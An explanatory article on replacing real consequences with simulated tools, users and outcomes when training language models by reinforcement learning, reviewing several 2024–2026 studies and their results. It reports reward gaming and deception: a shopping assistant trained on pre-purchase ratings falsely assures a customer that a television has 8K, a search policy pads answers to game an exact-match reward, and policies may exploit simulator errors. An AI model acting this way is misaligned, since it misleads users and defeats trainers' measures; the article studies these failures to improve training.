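# Simulated environments, simulated users and hindsight simulation as substitutes for real consequences in training language models

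## Why rewards are usually given before the consequences are known

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant or an agent that operates software. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program gives each output a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. For most open-ended requests, the reward depends on how the output looks. Its consequences, such as a purchase or a change of medication, come later, and usually nobody feeds them back into training.

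Some training methods try to replace the missing consequences with a simulator, meaning any program or model that produces what would follow the output. The simulator is often a second language model. It might write a software tool's reply, the user's next message, or the news that a product does not do what the buyer wanted. The reward is then based on this simulated result.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

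The best-known way to reward text without waiting for its effects is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as canonical the recipe that OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first teach a model to answer questions by having it imitate written examples, roughly 10,000 of them in that recipe. Then:

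1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. Human annotators read the responses and mark which one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. InstructGPT's reward model learned from 33,000 prompts.
4. The first model, which from here on is the policy (the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs), answers a further set of prompts, 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the kind that score well.

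The reward model in step 3 normally follows the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, then

```
P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

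Step 4 also includes a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Lambert says the penalty is needed because the reward is "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing a policy too strongly for the proxy makes it worse at what people wanted.

Three algorithms for updating the policy are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, scores them, and makes the better-than-expected ones more likely, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt and compares each with the rest of the group, so it does not need the learned estimate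 of expected reward that PPO uses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO.

In textbook reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of an environment, and the reward depends on the states that follow. In Lambert's example, a thermostat switches a heater on or off and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. In RLHF, the whole episode is one prompt and one response, with no change of state afterwards. If the thermostat were trained this way, a reader would reward it based on whether "heater on" looked like a sensible command, without measuring the resulting temperature.

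### A television with 8K resolution

A shopper asks an online assistant whether a television has 8K resolution, and the assistant says yes. The shopper rates the answer highly, buys the television, and finds at home that it does not have 8K. The rating was sincere, but it reflected what the shopper expected before buying the television, and only the rating was used in training.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings of this kind, with a language model playing the customer, and got such answers. In one transcript, the customer wanted the cheapest option with 8K resolution. The assistant had a product table that the customer could not see. It listed option A at $1,860 with 8K, option B at $1,010 with its resolution "not specified", and option C at $1,438 with 8K. The assistant recommended B, falsely assuring the customer that it had 8K resolution, and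 the customer bought it.

The same researchers also score each purchase by its true utility, meaning how well it served the customer, regardless of any rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Option C would have scored 1 and option A about 0.77, while B scores −1 if it turns out to lack 8K. The judge whose preferences supply the training signal sees the customer's requirement and the conversations with two shops, but not the product table, and picks the shop with the more satisfactory service. On that information, 8K for $1,010 is a better offer than 8K for $1,438, so even a more careful judge would choose it.

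Foresight feedback is a rating based on what the rater expects to happen. Liang and colleagues define its value as the utility the rater expects under their own beliefs about the world, which the assistant's output has just helped form. So a response can earn a higher rating by improving the outcome or by making the rater believe the outcome will be better.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Satisfaction may track usefulness fairly well among responses that were not optimised for it, but the link weakens once training favours whatever raises the rating. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists two forms of this problem, reward hacking and over-optimisation, among the documented failures of RLHF. The Kullback-Leibler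 penalty slows the drift, but it measures only distance from the starting model, so it does not depend on whether the television has 8K.

Rating outputs before their consequences are known can also undervalue those that would have turned out well. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call such ratings "prejudgement", since an expert judges an action before it has had any effect. They argue that this limits performance because a policy cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. An assistant that asks a clarifying question delivers nothing immediately, so rewards for single responses give it little reason to ask, even when the question would have led to a better document in less time.

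### Why trainers seldom wait for the real outcome

Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on real consequences. Developers could reward a language tutor according to exam results, and a health assistant according to resting heart rate and hours of sleep. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Developers already work this way when the result arrives within seconds and hurts nobody. For example, a model writes code, a computer runs it, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass. Lambert describes this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest of the three main kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text.

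Most consequences take longer to observe than the results of a test suite. An exam result comes months after the lesson, long after training has replaced the policy that gave the lesson. Real consequences are also expensive to collect. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons between two conversations for each kind of advice they studied, so using real customers would have meant 22,000 shopping trips to train one small model for one narrow job. Those customers would have to live with the results of bad advice, which a policy gives fairly often in the middle of training. That is tolerable when the advice is about televisions, but much less so when it is about medicine. Liang and colleagues cite the "material and ethical difficulties" of exposing real people to real consequences as their reason for simulating.

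Even if real outcomes were quick, cheap and harmless to obtain, trainers could observe the outcome of only one response in each situation. A shopper who has bought option B cannot go back, with the same needs and the same ignorance, and hear a different answer. Yet RLHF compares two responses to the same prompt, and GRPO needs a group of them. Trainers could randomly give different answers to different shoppers and compare the average outcomes, but this estimates how well a style of answer works across many people. Learning about one particular response this way would take a great many shoppers. Wu and colleagues want the average result over many possible continuations of a single conversation, and they call gathering these from human participants "costly and impractical". With a simulator, trainers can restart from the same point as often as they like.

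### The common form of simulated rewards

The simulation methods differ a good deal in their details, but one formula covers them. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output, and τ the trajectory, meaning everything relevant that happens after *y*. Let *R*(τ) be how good that trajectory is for the person concerned. Then

```
reward wanted:  r(x, y)     = E[ R(τ) ],      with τ drawn from P_real(τ | x, y)
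reward used:    r_sim(x, y) = E[ R_est(τ) ],  with τ drawn from P_sim(τ | x, y)
```

E is the expected value, the average over all the ways things might go. The first line averages the true value of what would really follow, and the second averages an estimated value over what a simulator produces. In practice, a trainer generates a few rollouts and averages their estimated values. A rollout is one run of the policy with an environment or a user, from first input to end. For Wu and colleagues, τ is the rest of the conversation. For Liang and colleagues, it is the sequence of world states and human actions after the conversation has ended, and *R* is the sum of the rewards along that sequence, with later ones counting for less.

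Ordinary RLHF also fits the formula. The simulator is the rater's imagination, and much of what the rater imagines comes from the response *y*. In hindsight feedback, the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating, so a sampled τ replaces the imagined one.

Errors enter in three places. The television shows each of them:

- **The environment.** The simulator delivers an 8K television when the real one has only 4K.
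- **The user's behaviour.** The simulated shopper buys on the assistant's word, where many real shoppers would first look up the specification, or the other way round.
- **The evaluator**, the person or model that turns a rollout into a score. The rollout shows correctly that the television lacks 8K, and the evaluator still gives four out of five because the conversation was pleasant.

Liang and colleagues keep the first two apart in their mathematics. Their world model covers how states change and what the person can observe, and a separate model of human behaviour covers how the person's mind changes and what they then do. Both shape *P*_sim, while the evaluator is *R*_est. The total error therefore splits exactly into two parts:

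```
r_sim − r  =  ( E_sim[R_est] − E_sim[R] )  +  ( E_sim[R] − E_real[R] )
               evaluator                       environment and user
```

More rollouts remove the random scatter of a small sample but do not shrink either part, so the average settles on *r*_sim, which may be wrong.

How much harm an error does depends on whether it varies with *y*. If the evaluator gives every shopping conversation half a point too much, comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not change, for the reason given above for Bradley-Terry scores. GRPO's comparison within a group removes the surplus in the same way. Suppose instead that the simulator gives 8K resolution to whichever television the assistant described as having it. This error could be tiny on average over many honest conversations, but a false claim of 8K resolution now earns the same reward as a true one. The policy can learn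 to make such false claims, which is simulator exploitation, so a simulator that is accurate on average can still be a poor source of reward.

### Executable and emulated environments

A simulated user has to be a model of some kind, because nobody can run a person as a program, but an environment can be either a model or executable. In an executable environment, real code runs and changes a real database or file system. For example, to cancel a customer's order, an agent calls a function that changes a row in a database. A query ten steps later returns "cancelled" because the row now contains that word. Silver and Sutton's "execution feedback", where an agent runs code and observes the result, comes from this kind of environment.

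In an emulated environment, a language model reads a description of the cancellation function and the calls so far, then writes the text that the function would plausibly return. No database row stores the order's status, so ten steps later the status is correct only if the emulating model takes the earlier cancellation into account.

An executable environment can still be a simulator in the sense of the formula. Its database may be a copy full of invented customers, and it may lack a refund rule that the live shop applies. Its errors are at least repeatable, because the same call in the same state normally returns the same result, and a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it. However, somebody has to write the functions, fill the database and devise a check for every task. An emulated environment needs little more than a description in words, so developers can train a model on tools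 that nobody has built yet or that are too risky to use for practice, such as bank transfers. But its errors can occur at any step and may not recur in the next run.

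## Language models that play tools and environments

Many systems that train policies in emulated environments also use a language model to set the reward. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such framework, Simia-RL, from Microsoft and two American universities. In Simia-RL, OpenAI's o4-mini plays the environment and then judges whether the policy has succeeded.

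### One training step in an emulated environment

Suppose the policy is learning to serve an airline's customers. It starts with the airline's rules and the tool specifications, which give the name of each tool and the arguments it takes. From there, Simia-RL works like this:

1. The policy reads the conversation so far and issues a tool call, such as a request for a customer's details.
2. A program gives o4-mini the rules, the tool specifications, the history, the new call and a reference trajectory, which is a recorded conversation that serves as sample data.
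3. o4-mini checks the format of the call. If the format is wrong, it writes an error message that explains why.
4. If the format is right, o4-mini looks for a matching result in the reference trajectory and reuses it. If it finds none, it makes up a reasonable one.
5. The policy carries on from this result. When it addresses the customer instead of calling a tool, o4-mini writes the customer's reply too.
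6. At the end of the task, or when the rounds run out, o4-mini reads the whole conversation and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Its instructions say that fulfilling the customer's request does not count as success if the agent broke the rules on the way.
7. GRPO compares this reward with the rewards of other rollouts of the same task (the group has 16) and updates the policy.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task.

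In an example from Li and colleagues, the simulator invents data in step 4, when the policy looks up a customer called Nina Cho. The reference trajectory doesn't include this lookup, so the simulator keeps the reservation details it already has and fills in the other fields with plausible values, such as a home at 123 Main St, New York.

These inventions can differ between rollouts of the same task because o4-mini runs at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its word choices partly random. One rollout might give the customer a regular membership and another a gold one, which could decide whether a refund is allowed under many airlines' rules. GRPO would then attribute a difference in reward to the policy when it came from the simulator, though larger groups of rollouts average out some of this noise.

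Using one model for both the environment and the evaluation creates a problem that is harder to fix. If o4-mini wrongly treats a cancelled ticket as freeing up a voucher, it may write a tool result that contains this error, and it will probably miss the error when it grades the conversation. A separate evaluator might catch it.

### What reinforcement learning added in Simia-RL

Li and colleagues tested the trained policies on two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, an agent serves the customers of an airline and a retailer. Its tools act on an executable database, but a language model, GPT-4.1, again plays the customer, so even this test is partly simulated. OfficeBench covers office work with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They trained the policy on tasks that need one application and tested it on tasks that need two or three.

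Before any reinforcement learning, the policies went through supervised fine-tuning, which means training to imitate example conversations. These examples were simulated as well. GPT-5 and o4-mini each wrote whole conversations in one go, including the customer's words, the agent's words and the tool results. The average scores, in percent of tasks solved, were:

| Policy and benchmark | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
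|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, tau2-bench | 23.8 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tau2-bench | 14.7 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning in the emulated environment added about two or three points on tau2-bench, a gain Li and colleagues call slight, and seven on OfficeBench.

They also trained the OfficeBench policy in the real environment, and it scored 60.8% on two-application tasks and 28.6% on three-application tasks, lower than the 64.7% and 34.5% it scored after training in the emulated environment. They attribute the difference to feedback, because the real software returns short, fixed failure messages while the simulator describes what went wrong. If they are right, the simulator helped because it didn't copy the real software faithfully. In their example, the simulator reported that a proposed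 meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the policy then found a time that worked.

I would not lean heavily on this comparison, though the direction is interesting.

The gap appears to be only two tasks, since most of the published two-application scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests a test set of 51 tasks. Li and colleagues present their method as working without the real test data, but their OfficeBench prompt includes it, so o4-mini had less to invent there than in the airline tasks. They did not compare their method with training in the real environment for tau2-bench, arguing that this environment needs a simulated user anyway.

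A later test suggests that the gains may be narrow. *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an 8-billion-parameter model from Li and colleagues' project on a wider set of benchmarks. The model averaged 38.5 across three tau2-bench domains, compared with 30.0 for Qwen3-8B without the project's training. The lead came from the airline and retail tasks, and the model scored lower on telecom tasks, with 15.1 against 20.8. On BFCL-v4, a general test of calling software functions, it scored 19.8 against 44.0. Its score on the multi-turn part was 1.5, which is so low that a mismatch in call formats may explain some of it. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their test cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitating tens of thousands of similar conversations.

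### Simulators that have the answer in front of them

Language models are well suited to simulating web search because they already hold much of the information a search would find. Training a policy to search can take hundreds of thousands of queries, and commercial search engines charge for each one. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine with a language model that writes five short documents for each query.

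The documents an ordinary language model writes do not read like search results, so the researchers at Alibaba had a model answer questions using a real search engine and recorded its queries and the documents returned. A language model labelled each document "useful" if it contained enough to answer the query and "noisy" otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the simulator on these examples, so that changing one word in its prompt switches it between writing useful and noisy documents.

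During training, the share of noisy documents rises. If training has *m* steps, the probability of noise at step *i* is

```
p_i = p_start + ( (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3 ) × (p_end − p_start)
```

Halfway through training, the probability has risen only a third of the way from its starting value to its final value, and after three quarters of training it has risen about 61% of the way. The policy therefore learns the task format while the results are mostly good, and gets most of the bad results late.

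The reward is calculated by a formula rather than judged by a model. The formula counts the words that the policy's answer shares with the correct answer and penalises extra words. Sun and colleagues first tried rewarding exact matches, but the policy began producing very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. The fault was in the evaluator, so a real search engine would not have prevented it.

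All policies used real Google results in the final test, which covered seven sets of factual questions. With a 7-billion-parameter simulator, the policy did about as well as one trained with a real search engine, and with a 14-billion-parameter simulator it did better. The advantage is modest. *Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for ZeroSearch and for Search-R1, which trains with real search, on the four question sets that require combining several facts. With the base Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, both average 29.3%. With the version tuned to follow instructions, ZeroSearch averages 29.0% and Search-R1 27.5%.

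Sun and colleagues put the question and its correct answer in the simulator's prompt to make up for gaps in the simulator's knowledge. A real search engine does not have this information. The simulator can supply the answer even when the query is badly worded, so training may do less to teach the policy to write good queries. The noisy documents do not remove this problem, because the chance of noise depends on the training step and not on the query. The results with Google suggest that the problem did little harm on factual questions, but it could matter more on tasks where the main difficulty is finding the right query.

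Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, extended the idea from search to tools in general. Their Generalist Tool Model (GTM) has 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to answer in about half a second. For training data, they had a language model write specifications for tools in areas such as finance and medicine, and added others from existing collections, for a total of more than 20,000. A language model then generated plausible calls and results for each tool, along with deliberately faulty calls and suitable error messages, so GTM learned from predicted results rather than the output of working tools. Automatic checks removed examples with the wrong format or contradictory contents.

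Ren and colleagues used it to train policies for three jobs and tested them with the real tools:

| Tool | Policy trained with GTM | Policy trained with the real tool | Total training time, GTM and real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.417 | 0.424 | 5,255 s and 33,092 s |
| Document retrieval | 0.341 at best, then a collapse | 0.417 | not compared |
| Checker for graphics-processor code | 5% of tasks | 8% of tasks | 5,518 s and 61,003 s |

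The search and retrieval figures are validation scores. The code checker figures are the share of tasks on which the policy's program ran correctly and at least as fast as the standard program.

GTM's training data includes many tools that resemble search, and simulating search barely reduced the policy's performance. For retrieval, Ren and colleagues removed every similar tool from the training data. The policy improved for about 40 steps and then collapsed, which they attribute to accumulating errors. It collapsed even though GTM, like ZeroSearch's simulator, based its search and retrieval results on the correct answers. For the code checker, they had to fine-tune GTM on records of the real checker's outputs, so they still needed the real tool, but at an earlier stage.

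### Training on tools that nobody has built

Both search simulators imitate existing tools. In Wang and colleagues' method, Model-as-Tools Reasoning (MTR), language models also invent the tools. One model reads a question and writes specifications for tools that might help answer it. A second model acts as the agent and calls the tools, and a third writes their results from its own knowledge, without seeing the correct answer.

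Wang and colleagues kept the conversations that ended in a correct answer and passed checks on format and length, which were about 60% of the total, and fine-tuned a policy on 100,000 of them. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on the known answer to each question. The reward is 1.0 if both the final answer and the answer in the policy's intermediate reasoning are correct, and 0.8 if only the final answer is correct. Each repetitive loop of tool calls reduces the reward by 0.1.

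On the four sets of multi-fact questions, this raised the average score from 16.6% after fine-tuning to 29.4%, level with ZeroSearch and Search-R1. MTR did better than ZeroSearch on one set, Bamboogle (40.0% against 33.3%), but worse than Search-R1 on another, MuSiQue (10.5% against 18.2%).

At test time, ZeroSearch and Search-R1 used real search results, while MTR's policy still used invented tools played by a model. MTR's score shows that a policy can learn to query another model and combine the replies, but it is not evidence of transfer to real tools. The model that plays the tools is also instructed to include realistic web addresses, for instance from Wikipedia or Google Scholar. A policy trained on such results has no chance to learn that a page may not contain what a search result attributes to it.

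Responses are easy to grade when the correct answer is known, but most requests to an assistant have no answer key. For these, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) use checklists in *CM2*. They started from artificial conversations involving more than 5,000 tools, few of which anyone could run. For every turn, GPT-5 read the recorded conversation and wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights that add up to 1. In one example, a user wants to lease a van and the payments exceed a $500 target. One criterion, with a weight of 0.2, is whether the assistant proposes a cheaper option instead of going on to write a caption.

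If the policy calls a tool with exactly the same arguments as in the recorded conversation, the simulator returns the recorded result. Otherwise a 30-billion-parameter language model writes one, using other calls in the conversation as examples. The same model also judges the policy against the checklist. The user's messages come from the recording too, so a rollout ends early if the policy fails a criterion that must be met for the next message to make sense. Zhang and colleagues count among the forerunners of this kind of simulation ToolEmu, an early sandbox in which a language model plays the tools to help find risky behaviour in agents.

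The reward of a rollout is the weighted share of criteria met in each turn, averaged over the turns. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding individual steps as soon as they met a criterion. The policy learned faster at first, then collapsed. They attribute this to random errors by the simulated tools and the judge, which average out in a reward for a whole rollout but not in rewards for single steps.

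An 8-billion-parameter policy trained in this way rose from 18.6% to 26.8% on tau2-bench. Further imitation training on the same conversations left it at 18.4%, so the gain came from reinforcement learning and not just from more data. The model that served as its simulator and judge still scored higher, at 32.0%. On ToolSandbox, another benchmark with working tools and a simulated user, the policy rose from 56.2 to 68.2 and overtook that model's 65.2. A policy can therefore outperform the model that judges it, perhaps because checking a specific criterion is easier than doing the task.

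In a further run, Zhang and colleagues started with a stronger policy and trained it on conversations that used the same airline and retail tools as tau2-bench. Its average score rose from 32.0% to 41.4%. Its telecom score rose from 22.4% to 37.0%, although the training data contained no telecom tasks, which is better evidence of a general skill than the gains on familiar tools. The main training run used 64 graphics processors for 680 hours, so the method saves the work of building tools more than it saves computing.

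### A policy that writes its own tool results

In EnvACE, Xu and colleagues use the policy itself instead of a separate simulator. The policy issues a tool call, switches roles to write the result it expects from the tool, and then continues from that result. They call this world rehearsal. Their idea is that a model that has to predict the results of its actions will also choose better actions.

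Every output in a rollout, whether an action or a rehearsed tool result, gets the reward of the whole rollout. The algorithm then compares each action's reward with the average for actions, and each rehearsed result's reward with the average for rehearsed results. Both comparisons are used to update the same model. The training conversations come from Zhang and colleagues, and a separate 30-billion-parameter model acts as judge.

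In this arrangement, a successful rollout earns reward whether or not its rehearsed results match what a real tool would have returned. The policy could therefore earn reward by writing convenient results, such as an available seat on every flight, unless the judge rejects them.

The tests with working tools suggest that this did not dominate the training. On tau2-bench, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 36.7%, compared with 31.2% after standard GRPO. When Xu and colleagues used separate models for acting and rehearsing, the score was 35.5%. Most of the gain therefore remained without a shared model, which slightly weakens the claim that the policy acts better because it has learned how the environment behaves.

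To test the rehearsals more directly, a further experiment had the agent rehearse the task twice and summarise what it had learned before acting on the real tools. In a single run, this raised the tau2-bench score from 31.4% to 38.0% when the trained policy did the rehearsing, but only to 32.2% when the untrained model did. The trained policy's rehearsals evidently contained something useful about the real task, though either better planning or better prediction of tool results could explain this.

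The effect of EnvACE seems to depend on model size. On BFCL-v4's multi-turn tasks, it improved the 8-billion-parameter model from 42.1% to 45.3%, but the 4-billion-parameter model dropped from 37.3% to 29.6%. A small model may be too poor a simulator to learn from. Xu and colleagues also compared EnvACE with EnvScaler, which has programs generate executable environments. EnvACE averaged 32.9% over three benchmarks and EnvScaler averaged 31.9%, but such a small difference between separately trained models is weak evidence about whether emulated or executable environments are better.

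### Simulation as preparation for real training

After their retrieval policy collapsed, Ren and colleagues noticed that the simulated results had been good for the first 30 steps, so they trained another policy with GTM for 30 steps and with the real tool for the remaining 70. It reached 0.417, the same as the policy trained with the real tool throughout. This sped up the warm-up stage by only about 15%, but the simulator's errors no longer ruined the result.

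In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present DreamGym, a system built around this kind of transfer. Developed mainly at Meta, it trains agents for tasks such as using websites. Its simulator writes a clean list of the elements on a web page, without the underlying code. Chen and colleagues argue that training "does not require perfectly realistic environments", as long as the experience is varied and informative and actions have the right kind of effect.

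They fine-tuned the simulator on recorded steps from real environments to teach it those effects. Each record contains a state, an action and the next state, plus an explanation, written by a language model, of why the action led to that next state. During training, the simulator receives the task, the history and a few similar steps from a store of past experience. It reasons about the action, then writes the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the final step completes the task and 0 otherwise.

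The store begins with real records, and the simulator adds its own rollouts over time. This keeps the examples close to what the policy currently does, but it also lets an error enter the store and later serve as an example. A fixed store of real records would not have this risk.

DreamGym also generates new tasks by varying existing ones. It favours tasks on which the policy's rewards are mixed, since GRPO provides no training signal when all attempts at a task succeed or all fail. In an executable environment, somebody would have to check that each new task is possible. The simulator can respond to any task as if it were possible, so training doesn't require this check, but some tasks may be impossible on a real website.

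One of the tests is WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Chen and colleagues say it is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, partly because the sites can't be reset reliably. They report that DreamGym improved on all the methods they compared by more than 30% there. Where training in the real environment was practical but expensive, policies trained only in DreamGym performed as well as policies trained in the real environment with PPO and GRPO.

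The largest gain came from training policies first in DreamGym and then in the real environment. These policies did over 40% better than policies trained only in the real environment, while using less than a tenth of the real data. "Real" here means the benchmark's executable environment, not live websites with paying customers. The second stage still gives the policy a chance to unlearn habits that worked only in the simulator, a chance it would not get from simulated training alone.

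## How accurate emulated environments are, and whether models notice

A simulator's fidelity is how closely, by a stated measure, it matches what it simulates. How much a policy has to unlearn after training in the simulator depends on that fidelity.

Researchers measure a simulator's fidelity by checking whether it gives the right result for a single action when everything before that action is correct, whether its state stays consistent over many steps, and whether a plan that succeeds in it also succeeds in the real environment. A simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another. The last matters most for reward, because a trainer who rewards simulated success hopes to get real success.

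### Predicting the next result

Early results were poor. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 76,369 state transitions from text games and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it. The best score on non-trivial state changes was 59.9%.

*RLVR-World* (2025) used the same data and found that all models did much better on actions that left the state unchanged. An average over all actions can therefore overstate how good a simulator is. For example, a shopping agent might read twenty pages and make one purchase, and a simulator that gets every page right but the purchase wrong is 95% accurate. Training can widen this gap. *RLVR-World* trained a small simulator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct predictions. This added 34.7 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning on actions that changed nothing, but only 8.9 on actions that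 changed something.

A broader comparison comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, a different team from the one behind Simia-RL. They tested language models as simulators of five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), a shopping site (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench). Each simulator read a real history and a new action, then predicted the next result and whether the task was complete. A prediction counted only if it matched the real record exactly. The scores, in percent, included:

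| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

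Some of these failures probably come from wording. GPT-5 gained 36 points on SciWorld from three examples, which can't have taught it much science but did show it how the environment phrases its replies. Exact matching penalises a harmless paraphrase as heavily as an invented price. On StableToolBench, where replies vary most, the fine-tuned model scored 48.9% on exact matches but 79% on a measure of shared words. Wording can't explain all the failures, though, because no model without fine-tuning scored above 14% on shared words.

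Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but it needs recordings of the real environment. That is a problem for simulating tools that nobody has built yet, because there is nothing to record. Li and colleagues found that accuracy in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld levelled off after about 20,000 recorded rollouts, while accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000 examples. The ALFWorld and SciWorld simulators also had the advantage of a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The WebShop simulator, by contrast, had to guess what the shop stocked.

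*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests a simulator's ability to predict an action's effect separately from its ability to remember the state. Each of its 400 test cases, drawn from 167 executable environments, supplies the state before an action, and a program checks the simulator's prediction of what follows. The benchmark sorts cases by the action's outcome, the complexity of the state change and the number of arguments in the call, so errors on hard actions can be seen even when a simulator does well on easy ones.

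### How errors build up over a rollout

Suppose a simulator gets each result right with a probability of 98%, independently of all the others. The chance that a whole rollout is free of error is then

```
10 steps:   0.98^10  ≈ 0.82
30 steps:   0.98^30  ≈ 0.55
100 steps:  0.98^100 ≈ 0.13
```

At 30 steps, nearly half of all rollouts would contain at least one error.

Real errors are not independent, partly because some rollouts are harder to simulate than others. A simulator that is perfect on half of all rollouts and 96% accurate per step on the other half still averages 98% accuracy per step. But about 65% of its 30-step rollouts contain no errors, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer rollouts.

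Errors also lead to further errors, since the simulator bases each result on a history that includes its own mistakes. If it shows a cancelled booking as active, the policy may cancel it again, and the simulator may then grant a second refund and adjust the customer's balance to match. These further errors make faulty rollouts worse but don't change the chance that a rollout is error-free, which depends only on how the simulator performs while the history is still correct. Tests that check one result at a time miss this effect because they always supply a correct history.

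A simulator is less likely to contradict itself if it keeps a separate record of the state. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator that lets agents try out tool calls before making them for real, keeps a compact summary of what earlier calls have changed, and the language model reads this summary before writing the next result. The method still depends on the summary being correct.

### From simulated success to real success

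To test longer rollouts, Li and colleagues had seven language models act as agents inside the fine-tuned simulators. They then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment, meaning the benchmark's own program. If the simulator had described something important incorrectly, the replay would probably fail.

They report a consistency ratio, which is the success rate on replay divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment throughout. With the simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, the average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The ratio was lowest in WebShop because the simulator had to invent search results. When the researchers started rollouts from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

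A simulator can have a good ratio and still make errors that would distort a reward. With a second WebShop simulator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4-turbo had a ratio of 1.01 because it succeeded in 17.9% of tasks on replay and 17.7% when it worked in the real shop directly. In the simulator, however, it succeeded in 25.5% of tasks, so training with this simulator would have rewarded many purchases that fail in the real shop.

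The gap between simulated success and success on replay is a better guide to errors in the reward. With the Qwen simulator, some of the larger gaps were (in percent of tasks):

| Agent and environment | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Success working directly in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TextWorld | 100.0 | 69.4 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, TextWorld | 100.0 | 76.3 | 100.0 |
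| GPT-4-turbo, SciWorld | 50.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SciWorld | 45.6 | 58.0 | 66.0 |

In TextWorld, the simulator reported success on every task GPT-4o-mini attempted, but almost a third of these runs failed on replay. In SciWorld, it overestimated GPT-4-turbo's success and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The SciWorld errors nearly cancel out across the seven agents, whose average success was 42.1% in the simulator and 41.1% on replay. But reinforcement learning trains one policy at a time, so errors that cancel out across agents can still distort its rewards.

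Li and colleagues attribute many of the differences between agents to the simulator's training data. GPT-4o had produced all the rollouts in that data, and weaker agents often ended up in situations that it rarely encountered. So they trained two new SciWorld simulators, one on 4,000 rollouts from GPT-4o and the other on 1,000 rollouts from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, the more varied data raised the consistency ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. If the test set had 195 tasks, which would fit the published percentages, the number of successful replays rose from 12 to 20.

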